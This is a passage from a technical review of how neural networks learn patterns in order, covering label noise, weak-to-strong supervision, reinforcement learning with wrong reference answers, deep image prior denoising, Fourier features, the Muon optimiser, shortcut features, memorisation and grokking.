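Most of the evidence so far comes from noise that researchers added. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) instead paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the CIFAR training photographs. For CIFAR-10N, three people labelled each of the 50,000 photographs. About 18% of the individual labels were wrong, and taking a majority vote reduced this to 9.03%. The "worst" set uses a wrong label wherever any of the three people made a mistake, so 40.21% of its labels are wrong. For CIFAR-100N, one person labelled each photograph, and 40.20% of the labels were wrong.

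The workers mostly confused similar things, such as trucks with cars and snakes with worms. Some of their "errors" were arguably correct. For example, when a photograph showed a man holding a flatfish, workers tended to choose "man", but the official label was "flatfish".

Wei and colleagues also showed that the errors depended on more than the class. They divided each class into five groups of similar photographs and found that error patterns differed between the groups. For comparison, they made artificial errors that matched the original rate of confusion between each pair of classes, but chose the photographs to mislabel at random.

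A 34-layer network memorised human labelling errors more readily than artificial ones at the same noise rate. Wei and colleagues suggest that people tend to mislabel ambiguous or misleading images. This fits the kernel theory, in which errors shared by similar images lie more in the modes that the network learns fast.

Ordinary training on the "worst" labels gave a test accuracy 9.00 points lower than training on matching artificial noise. The gap was 4.35 points for the majority-vote labels and only 1.20 points on CIFAR-100N. The 9.00-point gap probably overstates the problem for a typical dataset, because the "worst" set is a deliberate collection of mistakes on images that people find difficult.

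Methods that exploit early learning did better. On the "worst" labels, a later version of Co-teaching did 2.63 points worse on human errors than on artificial ones, and DivideMix did 0.29 points worse, while ELR did 1.64 points better. Human errors therefore make early stopping less reliable, but networks still learn enough of the true pattern early for these methods to work.

### Learning from a weaker model

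The errors are also systematic when the labels come from another model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small language model on correct labels, used it to label new examples and then trained a much larger model on those labels. To measure the result, they used the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

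(student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

The value is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if the teacher's mistakes do no harm. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the student typically recovered about half of the gap. An extra loss term that rewards confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The student recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot responses people prefer. Burns and colleagues note that a strong student could also learn to imitate its teacher's errors, since ordinary training rewards it for doing so.

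Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculated how much early stopping can help. The teacher and student networks each have one hidden layer of fixed random units, and only the output weights are trained. The teacher has a limited number of units and learns from the true function. The student is infinitely wide and learns only from the teacher's outputs. As in the linear model, the student fits each mode of those outputs at a speed set by that mode's eigenvalue, so without early stopping it eventually reproduces the teacher, including its mistakes.

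Suppose the true function is a single pattern with mean square 1, and the teacher's squared error is 0.1. In their analysis, the teacher then reproduces on average 90% of the pattern. The missing 10% contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the error. The remaining 0.09 comes from spurious patterns produced by the teacher's particular random units, mostly in slower modes. A student that learns the true pattern and stops before learning the spurious ones has an error on the order of 0.01, the square of the teacher's error. No stopping time can bring the error below 0.01, because the teacher's labels don't contain the missing 10%.

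If the student learns different parts of the true function at different speeds, there may be no stopping time that suits all of them, and the improvement can be smaller. The analysis also assumes unlimited data and relies on an approximation, though it closely matches simulations.

Two papers reached compatible conclusions in other settings. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, with enough data, an early-stopped student predicts the true label of every training example, including those its teacher labelled wrongly. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows that in ridge regression a student can compensate for a teacher trained with too small a penalty.

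In the model of Oliveira and Paquette, early stopping helps because most of the teacher's errors lie in slow modes. Burns and colleagues warn that this kind of advantage may not last, because future models will probably have learned much about how people behave, which could make human errors easy to imitate. Those errors would then lie in fast modes, and early stopping couldn't remove them.

### Language models trained on wrong answers

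Language models learn much of their mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO, weights each answer by how far its reward rₖ is from the average for that problem:

Aₖ = (rₖ − mean) / (standard deviation)

A wrong reference answer misleads the model only if the model sometimes gives that answer. Otherwise every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

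Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 mathematics problems, half of them with wrong reference answers. They measured accuracy by whether the model's most common answer to each problem was correct. Early in training, accuracy rose at a similar rate whether the reference answers were correct or wrong, but it later fell behind on the problems with wrong references. They attribute the early gains to shared parameters, through which learning to solve one problem helps with others.

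Their method waits for this early phase, about five epochs in the best setting. It then takes the model's most common answer and substitutes it for the reference answer if it has become more frequent and has been the most common over the whole run. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, where the model scored 24.8% before training.

| Wrong references | Model never gives the wrong answer: GRPO | With correction | Model sometimes gives it: GRPO | With correction |
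|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

With 50% of the references wrong and the model sometimes giving those wrong answers, small-loss selection lowered the score from 35.5% to 18.1%, below that of the untrained model. Yang and colleagues explain that a small loss in this setting often means the model's answers were all correct or all incorrect, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

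Other researchers had reported that language models could learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked one of the datasets behind this claim and removed 16.4% of it, mostly because the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Training on the remaining wrong answers gave accuracy 8–10% lower than training on clean data, and was no better than rewarding the model only for formatting its answer correctly.

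Another test examined human mistakes in a dataset of questions paired with database queries. Of 600 examples, 372 contained errors. Training five models on the original examples instead of corrected ones lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much smaller losses in programming. They picked problems at random and reversed all the test results for a model's answers to them. The average score was within one point of the noise-free result at noise rates up to 20% and two points lower at 30%, but dropped sharply at 40%. These averages come from a few runs, and at 20% noise the data are also consistent with a loss of almost three points.

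The two papers tested different kinds of noise. Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise each time a problem appeared in training. Reversing all the rewards for a problem reverses the sign of every Aₖ, so at noise rate p the average signal is (1 − 2p) times the clean one. At p = 0.2, 60% of the signal remains, and the errors tend to cancel over repeated attempts. In Zhu and Kang's data, a wrong reference answer stays the same in every epoch, so repetition doesn't cancel the error.

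Plesner and colleagues also replaced the programming tests with language-model judges that predicted whether each answer would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 for real tests.

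## Changing the learning order: architectures, input encodings and optimisers, 2018–2026

According to the kernel theory, a network's architecture and inputs determine which components it fits first. Changing either, or the optimiser, should change that order, and researchers have tried all three. Most wanted cleaner images, sharper detail or faster training, so they did not always check how the changes affected the fitting of noise.

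### An untrained network that removes noise

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, trained a convolutional network on a single noisy image and nothing else. The network receives a fixed array of random numbers z and returns a picture f(z; θ). Gradient descent adjusts the parameters θ to minimise

‖f(z; θ) − x₀‖²

where x₀ is the noisy image. Each pixel value acts as a label. With about two million parameters, the network can fit almost any image, including pure noise.

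Ulyanov and colleagues gave the network four targets: a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the same photograph with its pixels shuffled, and white noise. The loss fell much faster for the first two. Shuffling keeps every pixel value and changes only the arrangement, so the arrangement must account for the difference in speed. They called this "high impedance to noise".

Researchers usually score denoising by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB). A 10 dB increase means the mean squared error has fallen to a tenth. On nine colour images with noise of standard deviation 25 on a scale of 0 to 255, the noisy images scored about 20.2 dB. After 1,800 steps, the network's output scored 29.22 dB, which corresponds to about an eighth of the original error. Averaging the outputs of the last steps raised the score to 30.43 dB, and also averaging across two runs raised it to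 31.00 dB. Two standard methods that also need no training images scored 31.42 and 30.26 dB.

The corruption returns if training continues. On a picture damaged by JPEG compression, the output lacked most of the blocky artefacts after 2,400 steps but reproduced them by 50,000 steps.

Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, found that the network fits low frequencies first, so stopping early acts as a low-pass filter. The frequencies here are those of patterns across the pixels of a single image.

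### Fixed filters and the order of learning

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*, traced the effect to the upsampling layers that image-generating networks usually contain. These layers enlarge an array by filling in values between neighbours, which amounts to convolution with a fixed smoothing filter.

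Researchers compared networks with fixed filters and networks that learned their filters. With fixed filters, fitting a synthetic brain scan took less than a tenth as many steps as fitting noise. With learned filters, the gap was smaller, and it almost vanished when the network had 16 times as many parameters as the image had values. All of these networks were convolutional, so convolution alone does not make a network fit images before noise.

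The theory covers a network with one hidden layer and a fixed filter. When the network is wide enough, its modes are sine and cosine waves, and each training step multiplies the error in mode i by about 1 − ησᵢ². The numbers σᵢ depend only on the filter, and wide smoothing filters make them large for low frequencies and tiny for high ones. If an image of n pixels contains only the p lowest frequencies, stopping training at the right time keeps all of the image and only about p/n of the noise, up to a constant factor.

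For a relative error of 0.1, the proof requires the number of channels to be at least 10⁸ times the number of pixels, multiplied by another large constant. However, the leading modes of a four-layer network with only 64 channels also resembled low-frequency waves and changed little over 3,500 steps.

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi found that the network fitted a checkerboard of pixels alternating between 0 and 1 as slowly as it fitted noise, even though the pattern is regular. Early stopping would therefore remove such a pattern from a photograph even if it belonged there.

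A smaller network can replace early stopping. On 100 noisy ImageNet photographs that scored 20.60 dB before denoising, a large network with fixed filters reached 28.08 dB when stopped at 1,500 steps. A version with a quarter as many channels, too small to fit all the noise, reached 27.84 dB after training almost to convergence.

### Stopping with only one noisy image

In practice there is no clean image to compare the output with, and the best time to stop varies from picture to picture. In *Early Stopping for Deep Image Prior*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) track the variance of the output over a window of 100 steps. The variance falls as the output settles near the clean image and rises as it starts to fit noise, so they stop at the minimum. On 1,024 photographs with real camera noise, the results were on average 0.92 dB below the best point in the run, and within 2 dB of it for over 95%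 of the images.

A second noisy photograph of the same scene would give a better signal. If its noise is independent and has variance σ², then the average squared difference between the network's output and the second photograph is

(error against the clean image) + σ²

The added constant does not move the minimum. *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates the second photograph with another colour channel of the same picture, or holds out about 2% of the pixels. In one example, the best step was 1,748 and the colour-channel rule stopped at 1,625. In another, with a different kind of noise, the best step was 2,761 and the rule stopped at 2,940.

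On a set of city photographs with Gaussian noise, the colour rule stopped 0.18 dB below the best point and the variance rule 2.75 dB below it. Fine, repeated detail can make the output fluctuate before it overfits, which causes the variance rule to pick the wrong stopping point. The colour rule works only if the noise differs between channels, so it would have failed in the ImageNet test of Heckel and Soltanolkotabi, who added the same noise to all three.

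### Fourier features

The preference for low frequencies is a problem for some tasks. A coordinate network represents an image as a function from pixel position to colour, so its response frequency is the same as the image frequency. Ordinary fully connected networks fit the slow, blurry variation first and learn the high frequencies so slowly that the image stays blurred.

Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, changed only the input. They replaced each coordinate v with a list of waves, aⱼcos(2πbⱼv) and aⱼsin(2πbⱼv), for a range of frequencies bⱼ. The inner product of two encoded positions is then

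Σⱼ aⱼ² cos(2πbⱼ(v − v′))

For two positions 0.01 apart, a wave of frequency 1 contributes cos(0.02π) ≈ 0.998 to the similarity of their encodings, so the positions are almost identical at that frequency. A wave of frequency 25 contributes cos(π/2) = 0, which makes them unrelated. Adding high frequencies to the encoding therefore lets the network learn different colours for neighbouring pixels without long training. In kernel terms, it raises the eigenvalues of the high-frequency modes.

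They tested the effect of the encoding's amplitudes aⱼ on a one-dimensional function, training on 32 evenly spaced points and testing at points between them. They set aⱼ = 1/jᵖ, so a smaller p gave more weight to high frequencies. As p fell, the training loss improved steadily, but the test loss was lowest at p = 1. The amplitudes of the target's waves also fell like 1/j on average, so the best encoding roughly matched the target.

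This experiment had no label noise. With too many high frequencies, the network matched the training points but was inaccurate between them, because each point had little influence on its surroundings. Learning high frequencies slowly therefore delays fitting noise and also helps the network fill gaps between training points smoothly. Giving high frequencies more weight in the encoding weakens both effects. For real images, Tancik and colleagues drew the frequencies at random and tuned their spread, which mattered much more than the shape of the distribution.

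### A different activation function

A ReLU unit is zero on one side of its kink and keeps rising on the other, so two units with neighbouring kinks compute nearly the same function. Changes to their weights add up when the target is smooth but largely cancel when it is jagged. In *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) calculated this effect for a network with one input, n evenly spaced kinks and trainable output weights. The largest eigenvalue of the units' Gram matrix is about n⁴ times the smallest, or 100 million times for 100 units.

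They then replaced ReLU with a "Hat" function, which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and is zero elsewhere. If the hats are narrow enough, each unit overlaps only its nearest neighbours, and the ratio of eigenvalues stays bounded however many units the network has. In an experiment with 8,000 hidden units and the target sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x), ReLU and tanh networks learned the low frequencies first, but the Hat network did not.

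The experiment changed the starting weights as well as the activation function. Their standard deviation was 0.8 in the Hat network and 0.1 in the others, and Xu and colleagues had shown in 2018 that large starting weights alone can disrupt the learning order. The eigenvalue calculation is therefore stronger evidence than the experiment.

Hong and colleagues present faster training as an advantage and cite earlier work in which the Hat function improved image classification, so good generalisation may not always require learning low frequencies before high ones. They did not add wrong labels in these experiments. The linear theory predicts that when some labels are wrong, early stopping would help little if the network fits all modes at similar speeds.

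### Slow high frequencies in scientific computing

A network that solves a differential equation usually has no label noise to avoid, and the high frequencies are part of the solution. Ainslie and colleagues give the example of turbulent flow simulators, which repeatedly predict the next state. Errors at the small scales the network failed to learn grow with each prediction and eventually make the simulation unstable.

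*On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* reviews several kinds of remedies. Frequency shifting moves a band of high frequencies down to low ones, trains a network on the shifted data and moves the result back. Frequency scaling stretches the input so that the target function varies more slowly. Hybrid methods combine networks with conventional solvers.

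Another remedy includes derivatives in the loss. Differentiating a wave of frequency k multiplies its amplitude by k, so a loss based on the squared residual of Poisson's equation, which has a second derivative, weights errors by k⁴. Without this weighting, an error at frequency 10 contributes about 7 × 10⁻⁷ as much to the gradient as an equal error at frequency 1, by the review's approximate formula for a tanh unit with an input weight of 1. The weighting multiplies this by 10⁴, which raises it only to 0.007. Networks trained this way generally still learn low frequencies first, and high derivatives can make training unstable.

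Frequency-based remedies assume that each frequency has its own learning speed. The November 2026 analysis by Ainslie and colleagues implies that the right remedy depends on why the error remains:

- If smooth training data are the cause, forcing with more strength at high frequencies is the remedy. The smooth forcing had a variance that fell like 1/k⁴, which slows the tenth wave by a factor of 10,000 in the single-layer linear model.
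- A model may lack some waves altogether. One of the five models represented only 32 of the 128 waves, and no amount of training can supply the others.
- If interactions between training examples are the cause, as in the fully connected nonlinear networks, speeding up chosen frequencies would not address it. Further training lowered the nearly flat error in these networks but kept its shape.

A method by Wang and Lai trains a sequence of networks, each on the error left by the one before. The remaining error moves to higher frequencies at each stage, and the method reduces it below the level near 10⁻⁵ where single networks stall.

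### How Muon changes the speeds

An optimiser can change the order without touching the network or its inputs. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, has become a common choice for language models, including DeepSeek-V4. It treats the gradient of each weight matrix as a sum of pieces:

G = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ

Each piece links an input direction vᵢ to an output direction uᵢ, and the singular value σᵢ is its strength. Gradient descent moves the weights along each piece in proportion to σᵢ. Muon averages recent gradients and then sets all the nonzero strengths to approximately 1. Theorists usually study a simpler version, spectral gradient descent, which skips the averaging and sets the nonzero strengths to exactly 1.

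Suppose a gradient has one signal piece of strength 10 and 99 noise pieces of strength 1. The signal makes up about half of the update's squared size under gradient descent and 1% under spectral gradient descent. If the weak pieces hold signal, the same change is an advantage. (The pieces are directions in a weight matrix, not eigenvectors of the kernel, so equal strengths do not make every kernel mode equally fast.)

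*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with spectral gradient descent in two-layer linear networks. In the earlier two-weight example, gradient descent learned the feature with correct value 1 long before the one with value 0.1. Spectral gradient descent increases every weight at the same constant speed, so the two features grow together, and the weaker one reaches its correct value first because that value is smaller.

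Random batches can restore part of the learning order. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) shows that Muon learns components in parallel when each step uses the whole dataset, but one after another when small batches make the gradient noisy. Noise makes the average step depend on the gradient's size again, as happens with an optimiser that uses only the gradient's sign. If the true gradient is as large as the noise's standard deviation, the average step is 0.68. If it is a tenth as large, the sign is right only 54% of the time and the average step falls to 0.08.

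### Signal against noise in the weak directions

*DynMuon* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2026) generalises both methods by replacing each strength σᵢ with σᵢᵖ, where p = 1 gives gradient descent and p = 0 gives Muon. In its approximation of training near a minimum, each mode has a curvature h, which measures how sharply the loss bends along it. A mode's remaining signal shrinks at a rate proportional to h^((p+1)/2), and each step adds noise with variance proportional to h^(p−1). The table compares a mode with 1% of the highest curvature to the highest-curvature mode, assuming equal gradient noise in both.

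| Exponent p | Speed relative to the strongest mode | Added noise variance relative to the strongest mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (gradient descent) | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0 (Muon) | 0.1 | 100 |
| −1 | 1 | 10,000 |

In this approximation Muon narrows the speed gap from 100 to 10 and pays for it with extra noise in the weak mode.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much signal remains in the low-curvature directions. In a small language model trained with Muon, Wu and colleagues found that after about 500 steps these directions held more of the remaining signal than the high-curvature ones, both in absolute terms and relative to their noise. Switching to p = −0.1 or −0.25 at that point lowered the validation loss, while −0.75 and −1 made training unstable. Their full method starts with a positive p, which favours the strong modes as gradient descent does, and ends with a slightly negative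 p. It reached the same loss as Muon in 10.6–26.5% fewer steps.

The result may not hold for other data. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), Muon did better than the standard optimiser AdamW on a small language model but worse on a small image model. The paper suggests that equal strength across directions helps when a task needs many of them and can hurt when a few are enough.

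### A fast direction with no information

Equalising learning speeds across directions helps most clearly when the fastest-learned direction is uninformative. *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment* (Braun, Bao and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a case from phase retrieval, in which a network must recover an unknown direction w from the squared values (w · x)². The inputs x have variance 1 in most directions and 1 + λ along an uninformative "spike" perpendicular to w.

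The network starts small and equally aligned with every direction. Under gradient descent with λ = 10, its components along the spike, the signal and each remaining direction initially grow at rates in the ratio 11:3:1. The network's alignment with the signal can therefore fall before it rises. Under spectral gradient descent, all the components grow at the same rate until those along the spike and the remaining directions level off, after which only the signal component keeps growing.

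Gradient descent also finds the signal eventually if its learning rate is small enough. For d-dimensional inputs, ignoring constants, the theorems give about √(d + λ) steps for spectral gradient descent and at most about λ log d for gradient descent, so they favour the spectral method only when the spike is strong. In 300-dimensional simulations with a strong spike, gradient descent failed at moderately large learning rates at which the spectral method still worked. When the signal lay among the directions of least variance, gradient descent stayed almost unaligned with it throughout the run, while the spectral method made substantial progress.

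The theory assumes unlimited data, so the network has no training set to memorise. It shows that Muon's approach can correct a misleading learning order, but does not establish what happens when some labels are wrong.

### When equal speeds call for earlier stopping

Learning components one at a time can help a network find structure that many examples share. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate four numbers from seven input formats into seven output formats, using only 14 of the 49 combinations. Plain gradient descent with random batches found a single rule that also worked for the other 35. Spectral gradient descent, also with random batches, fitted the 14 equally well but memorised them separately and failed on the other 35. Batch noise therefore does not always restore the useful learning order.

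In *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026) added wrong labels. Each input in their model is a matrix that combines a signal shared by its class with a "shortcut" unique to that example. The shortcut carries no information about the class, but a classifier can use it to memorise the label. In their main illustration, 100 training examples have shortcuts 125 times as strong as the signal, and each label is wrong with probability 0.45.

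When the shortcuts point in different directions, the first gradient contains one signal component and about 100 shortcut components, and spectral gradient descent gives them all the same strength. The shortcuts then let the classifier fit every training label at once, including the wrong ones. A new example's shortcut barely overlaps with those in the training set, so the signal determines the prediction and the classifier still does well.

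Further training undoes this. The signal contradicts the labels of the wrongly labelled examples, so they have a slightly higher loss and more influence on the next gradient. If the shortcuts are exactly orthogonal, the signal's weight stops growing at ½ ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.10, where this extra influence offsets the smaller number of wrongly labelled examples. The shortcut weights keep growing, and eventually small accidental overlaps between the training shortcuts and a new example's shortcut outweigh the signal, so accuracy falls to nearly chance. With random shortcuts, which are only approximately orthogonal, some signal survives, but gradient descent does much better after long training.

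The ranking reverses when all the shortcuts share a direction, because they then merge into a single component of the gradient, and the spectral method limits that component's strength. After long training, the spectral method classified new examples almost perfectly, while gradient descent's accuracy was close to chance.

For both arrangements, Braun and colleagues proved that a single spectral step can fit all the training labels and still generalise well, and that stopping there can give better generalisation than training further. Training accuracy is 100% from the first step, so early stopping in this model does not work by leaving the wrong labels unlearned. For the same reason, the later decline in generalisation cannot be detected from training accuracy.

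## When useful patterns are learned late or misleading ones early, 2020–2026

On photographs and digits, the patterns that networks learn first usually hold for new examples. On other tasks, a network can settle on a misleading pattern early, or learn the useful one only long after it has fitted the training set.

### Shortcuts that crowd out better features

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but may fail elsewhere. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets with several predictive features of varying simplicity. They counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needed fewer straight pieces to classify as accurately as that feature allows. With a "linear" feature, negative values belong to one class and positive values to the other, so one straight piece separates them. With a "7-slab"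 feature, the classes alternate in seven bands, so separating them takes six.

Shah and colleagues trained a network on a dataset with one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, any one of which was enough to determine the label. They then shuffled feature values among the test examples to see which features the network used. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others had no effect. In their experiment with paired digits and photographs, four standard image classifiers ignored the photographs, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

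In those datasets the simple feature always predicted the label correctly, so relying on it did not reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. In another dataset, the linear feature carried no information for 10% of the examples, so it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each 7-slab feature allowed 100%. Networks trained on the slabs alone reached 100% on test data, but networks that also had the linear feature relied on it exclusively and scored about 95%. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 100%, so they had apparently memorised most of the examples that the linear feature misclassified.

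The linear model suggests why a slow feature may never catch up. Suppose a fast and a slow feature both match the label on every training example, and contribute u and v to an output that should equal 1. With very small steps,

du/dt = a(1 − u − v), and dv/dt = b(1 − u − v)

The contributions grow in the ratio a to b and stop when they add up to 1. If a is 100 times b, the fast feature supplies 99% of the answer however long training lasts. Splitting the training error into modes would not reveal this, because both features produce the same pattern, the labels, on the training set.

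Shah and colleagues used artificial data and only conjectured that their conclusions hold more widely. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism for networks that classify infrared scientific images: once a network has fit most of the samples using simple spectral cues, little error remains to drive the learning of more complex structure.

Which features a network relies on depends on its design and its data, and both can change. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced ReLU with an activation function tuned on images that contained a digit and a photograph, where only the photograph predicted the label. Ordinary ReLU networks did no better than chance on these images, while networks with the new function relied more on the photograph. However, the tuning required data that already separated the two features, and with enough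 training the networks went back to relying mainly on the digit.

More data can also help. Marty and colleagues treat learning as compression, which minimizes the length of a rule plus the length of the corrections it needs. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time needs about 0.29 bits of correction per label. A perfect rule that takes 10,000 more bits to describe therefore gives a shorter total after about 35,000 examples. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks learned features in the predicted order. But if the shortcut is right on every training example, as the digits were, it needs no corrections, so under this theory switching would not shorten the total however large the dataset.

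### Parity and the patterns of a small sample

For parity, the modes that networks learn fast contain almost nothing useful. Zhou, Zhang and Xu (2024) calculated the Fourier transform of the parity function in *A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network*. For strings of length ten, when every entry has the same frequency k, the component has size |sin k|¹⁰, which is 1 at k = π/2 but only about 0.0006 at k = 0.5.

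Xu and colleagues used 200 of the 1,024 strings in 2019. A random sample of that size has a typical sampling error of about 0.06 at k = 0.5, roughly 100 times the true value, which supports their explanation that the network learned artefacts of the sample.

Zhou and colleagues found that a larger sample can help the network generalize. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on half of the strings. The test loss rose at first, while the network fitted the spurious low frequencies, and then fell. The network eventually classified all the remaining strings correctly. The loss fell earlier when the training set was larger, as expected, because a larger sample has weaker spurious components.

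In the harder version of the task, the label is the parity of a few unknown entries in a longer string. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) attributes the difficulty to a lack of intermediate steps, because parity does not break down into correlations among fewer entries. If three entries matter, knowing two of them predicts the label no better than knowing none, so gradient descent can't reduce the loss by finding only some of them.

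### Rare examples that are worth memorising

Ordinary photographs also contain useful patterns that networks learn slowly. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested whether networks need to memorise unusual examples to predict well. They scored each training example with Feldman's measure of memorisation, which is how much training on the example raises the chance that a network predicts its label. Retraining without each example in turn would take millions of runs, so they trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks trained with a given photograph to those trained without it.

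On ImageNet, about 32% of the training photographs had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The difference is modest, partly because the memorised photographs included mislabelled ones as well as rare ones.

A more direct test looked for pairs in which training on a memorised photograph raised the chance of classifying a particular test photograph correctly by at least 15 percentage points. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test photographs. For 774 of these, only one training photograph had that much influence. Removing the influential training photographs, at most about 2% of the dataset, lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected photographs, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%.

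Some of this benefit is an artefact of how people collected the images. The pairs with the strongest influence were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of those pairs showed similar-looking images from different sources. Another objection is that Arpit and colleagues had used dropout to reduce the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy. Feldman and Zhang reply that those networks still memorised many random labels and fitted nearly all the true ones.

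Limiting memorisation would therefore hurt uncommon groups most. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) adds that balancing the dataset may not be enough, because a bias towards simplicity can widen the performance gap between equally large groups if one is more complex for the network.

### Telling a rare example from a wrong label

Feldman and Zhang measured memorisation, not training speed. A small extension of Chatterjee and Zielinski's shared-feature example connects memorisation to training speed. Suppose ten photographs of one class share a feature, and one of them is mislabelled. An eleventh photograph is correctly labelled but shares no feature with the others. Each photograph also has a feature of its own.

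A linear model learns the average label of the ten photographs 11 times as fast as anything else. It learns the other two parts, the wrong label's departure from that average and the label of the eleventh photograph, at the same speed, so it can't fit a larger fraction of that rare label than of the error, no matter when training stops.

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, looked for a difference after training instead. Their method has three steps:

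1. Split the dataset into two halves and train a network on the first half until it fits every label.
2. Continue training the same network on the second half only.
3. For each example in the first half, record the epoch after which the network never again predicts its given label. This is the second-split forgetting time.

The second half contains many correctly labelled photographs that resemble a mislabelled one, and training on them pushes the network's prediction for the mislabelled photograph back towards its true class. It contains few that resemble a rare photograph, so the network forgets the rare photograph's label more slowly. Maini and colleagues proved this for a linear classifier, assuming that the second half has no rare or mislabelled examples. With unlimited training, the classifier forgets the rare examples too.

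They tested the method with 10% of the labels replaced by random wrong ones. The table shows the probability that each measure ranks a mislabelled example as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one.

| Dataset | Epoch when learned | Share of epochs correct in first training | Forgetting time | Learning and forgetting combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
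| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.865 | 0.926 |

On CIFAR-10, forgetting time does far better than learning time but only slightly better than the share of epochs with a correct prediction. On CIFAR-100 that share beats forgetting time, so the paper's claim that forgetting time outperforms the alternatives on every dataset is wrong.

Forgetting time is less likely than learning time to flag rare but useful examples. In a version of CIFAR-100 with 500 photographs in some subgroups and only 32 in others, learning time depended closely on subgroup size, but forgetting time hardly did. On CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, removing the soonest-forgotten photographs improved test accuracy. Removing the last-learned ones did little better than removing photographs at random, evidently because the networks had learned many valuable examples late.

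The method needs a suitable learning rate, since the network forgets almost nothing at a very low rate and almost everything at a very high one. It also needs the second half to contradict the label errors, but human errors often repeat across similar images, so the second half could reinforce them.

Correctly labelled examples can also look mislabelled. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, it quickly forgot horses against blue backgrounds and planes against green ones. Classifying by background colour gets these photographs wrong, so deleting them as errors would make the network rely more on the background.

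### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found an extreme case of late learning. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on tables of arithmetic such as division modulo 97. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol and had to fill in half of each table from the other half.

Training accuracy became nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to become nearly perfect. Validation loss rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, so standard early stopping would have ended the run near step 100, long before the network could solve division problems it hadn't been trained on.

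Such long delays were typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. With more data, validation accuracy rose sooner after training accuracy. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise within the allotted time even when trained on 95% of the table.

Zhou and colleagues attribute grokking to a mismatch between the frequencies a network learns first and those that matter on test data. In their clearest example, the target is sin(6x) and the training set has 65 points. They chose 20 points where sin(6x) nearly equals sin(x) and 10 where it nearly equals sin(3x), then spaced the other 35 evenly. After 2,000 epochs, the network's output resembled sin(x), which fits many training points but is wrong almost everywhere else. The test loss rose during this phase, and the network matched sin(6x) only much later. With 65 evenly spaced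 points, the delay disappeared.

This shows that the usual order of learning, from low to high frequency, can produce grokking if the sample is misleading. But the sample was deliberately misleading, and none of the three examples used the modular arithmetic in which Power and colleagues had found grokking.

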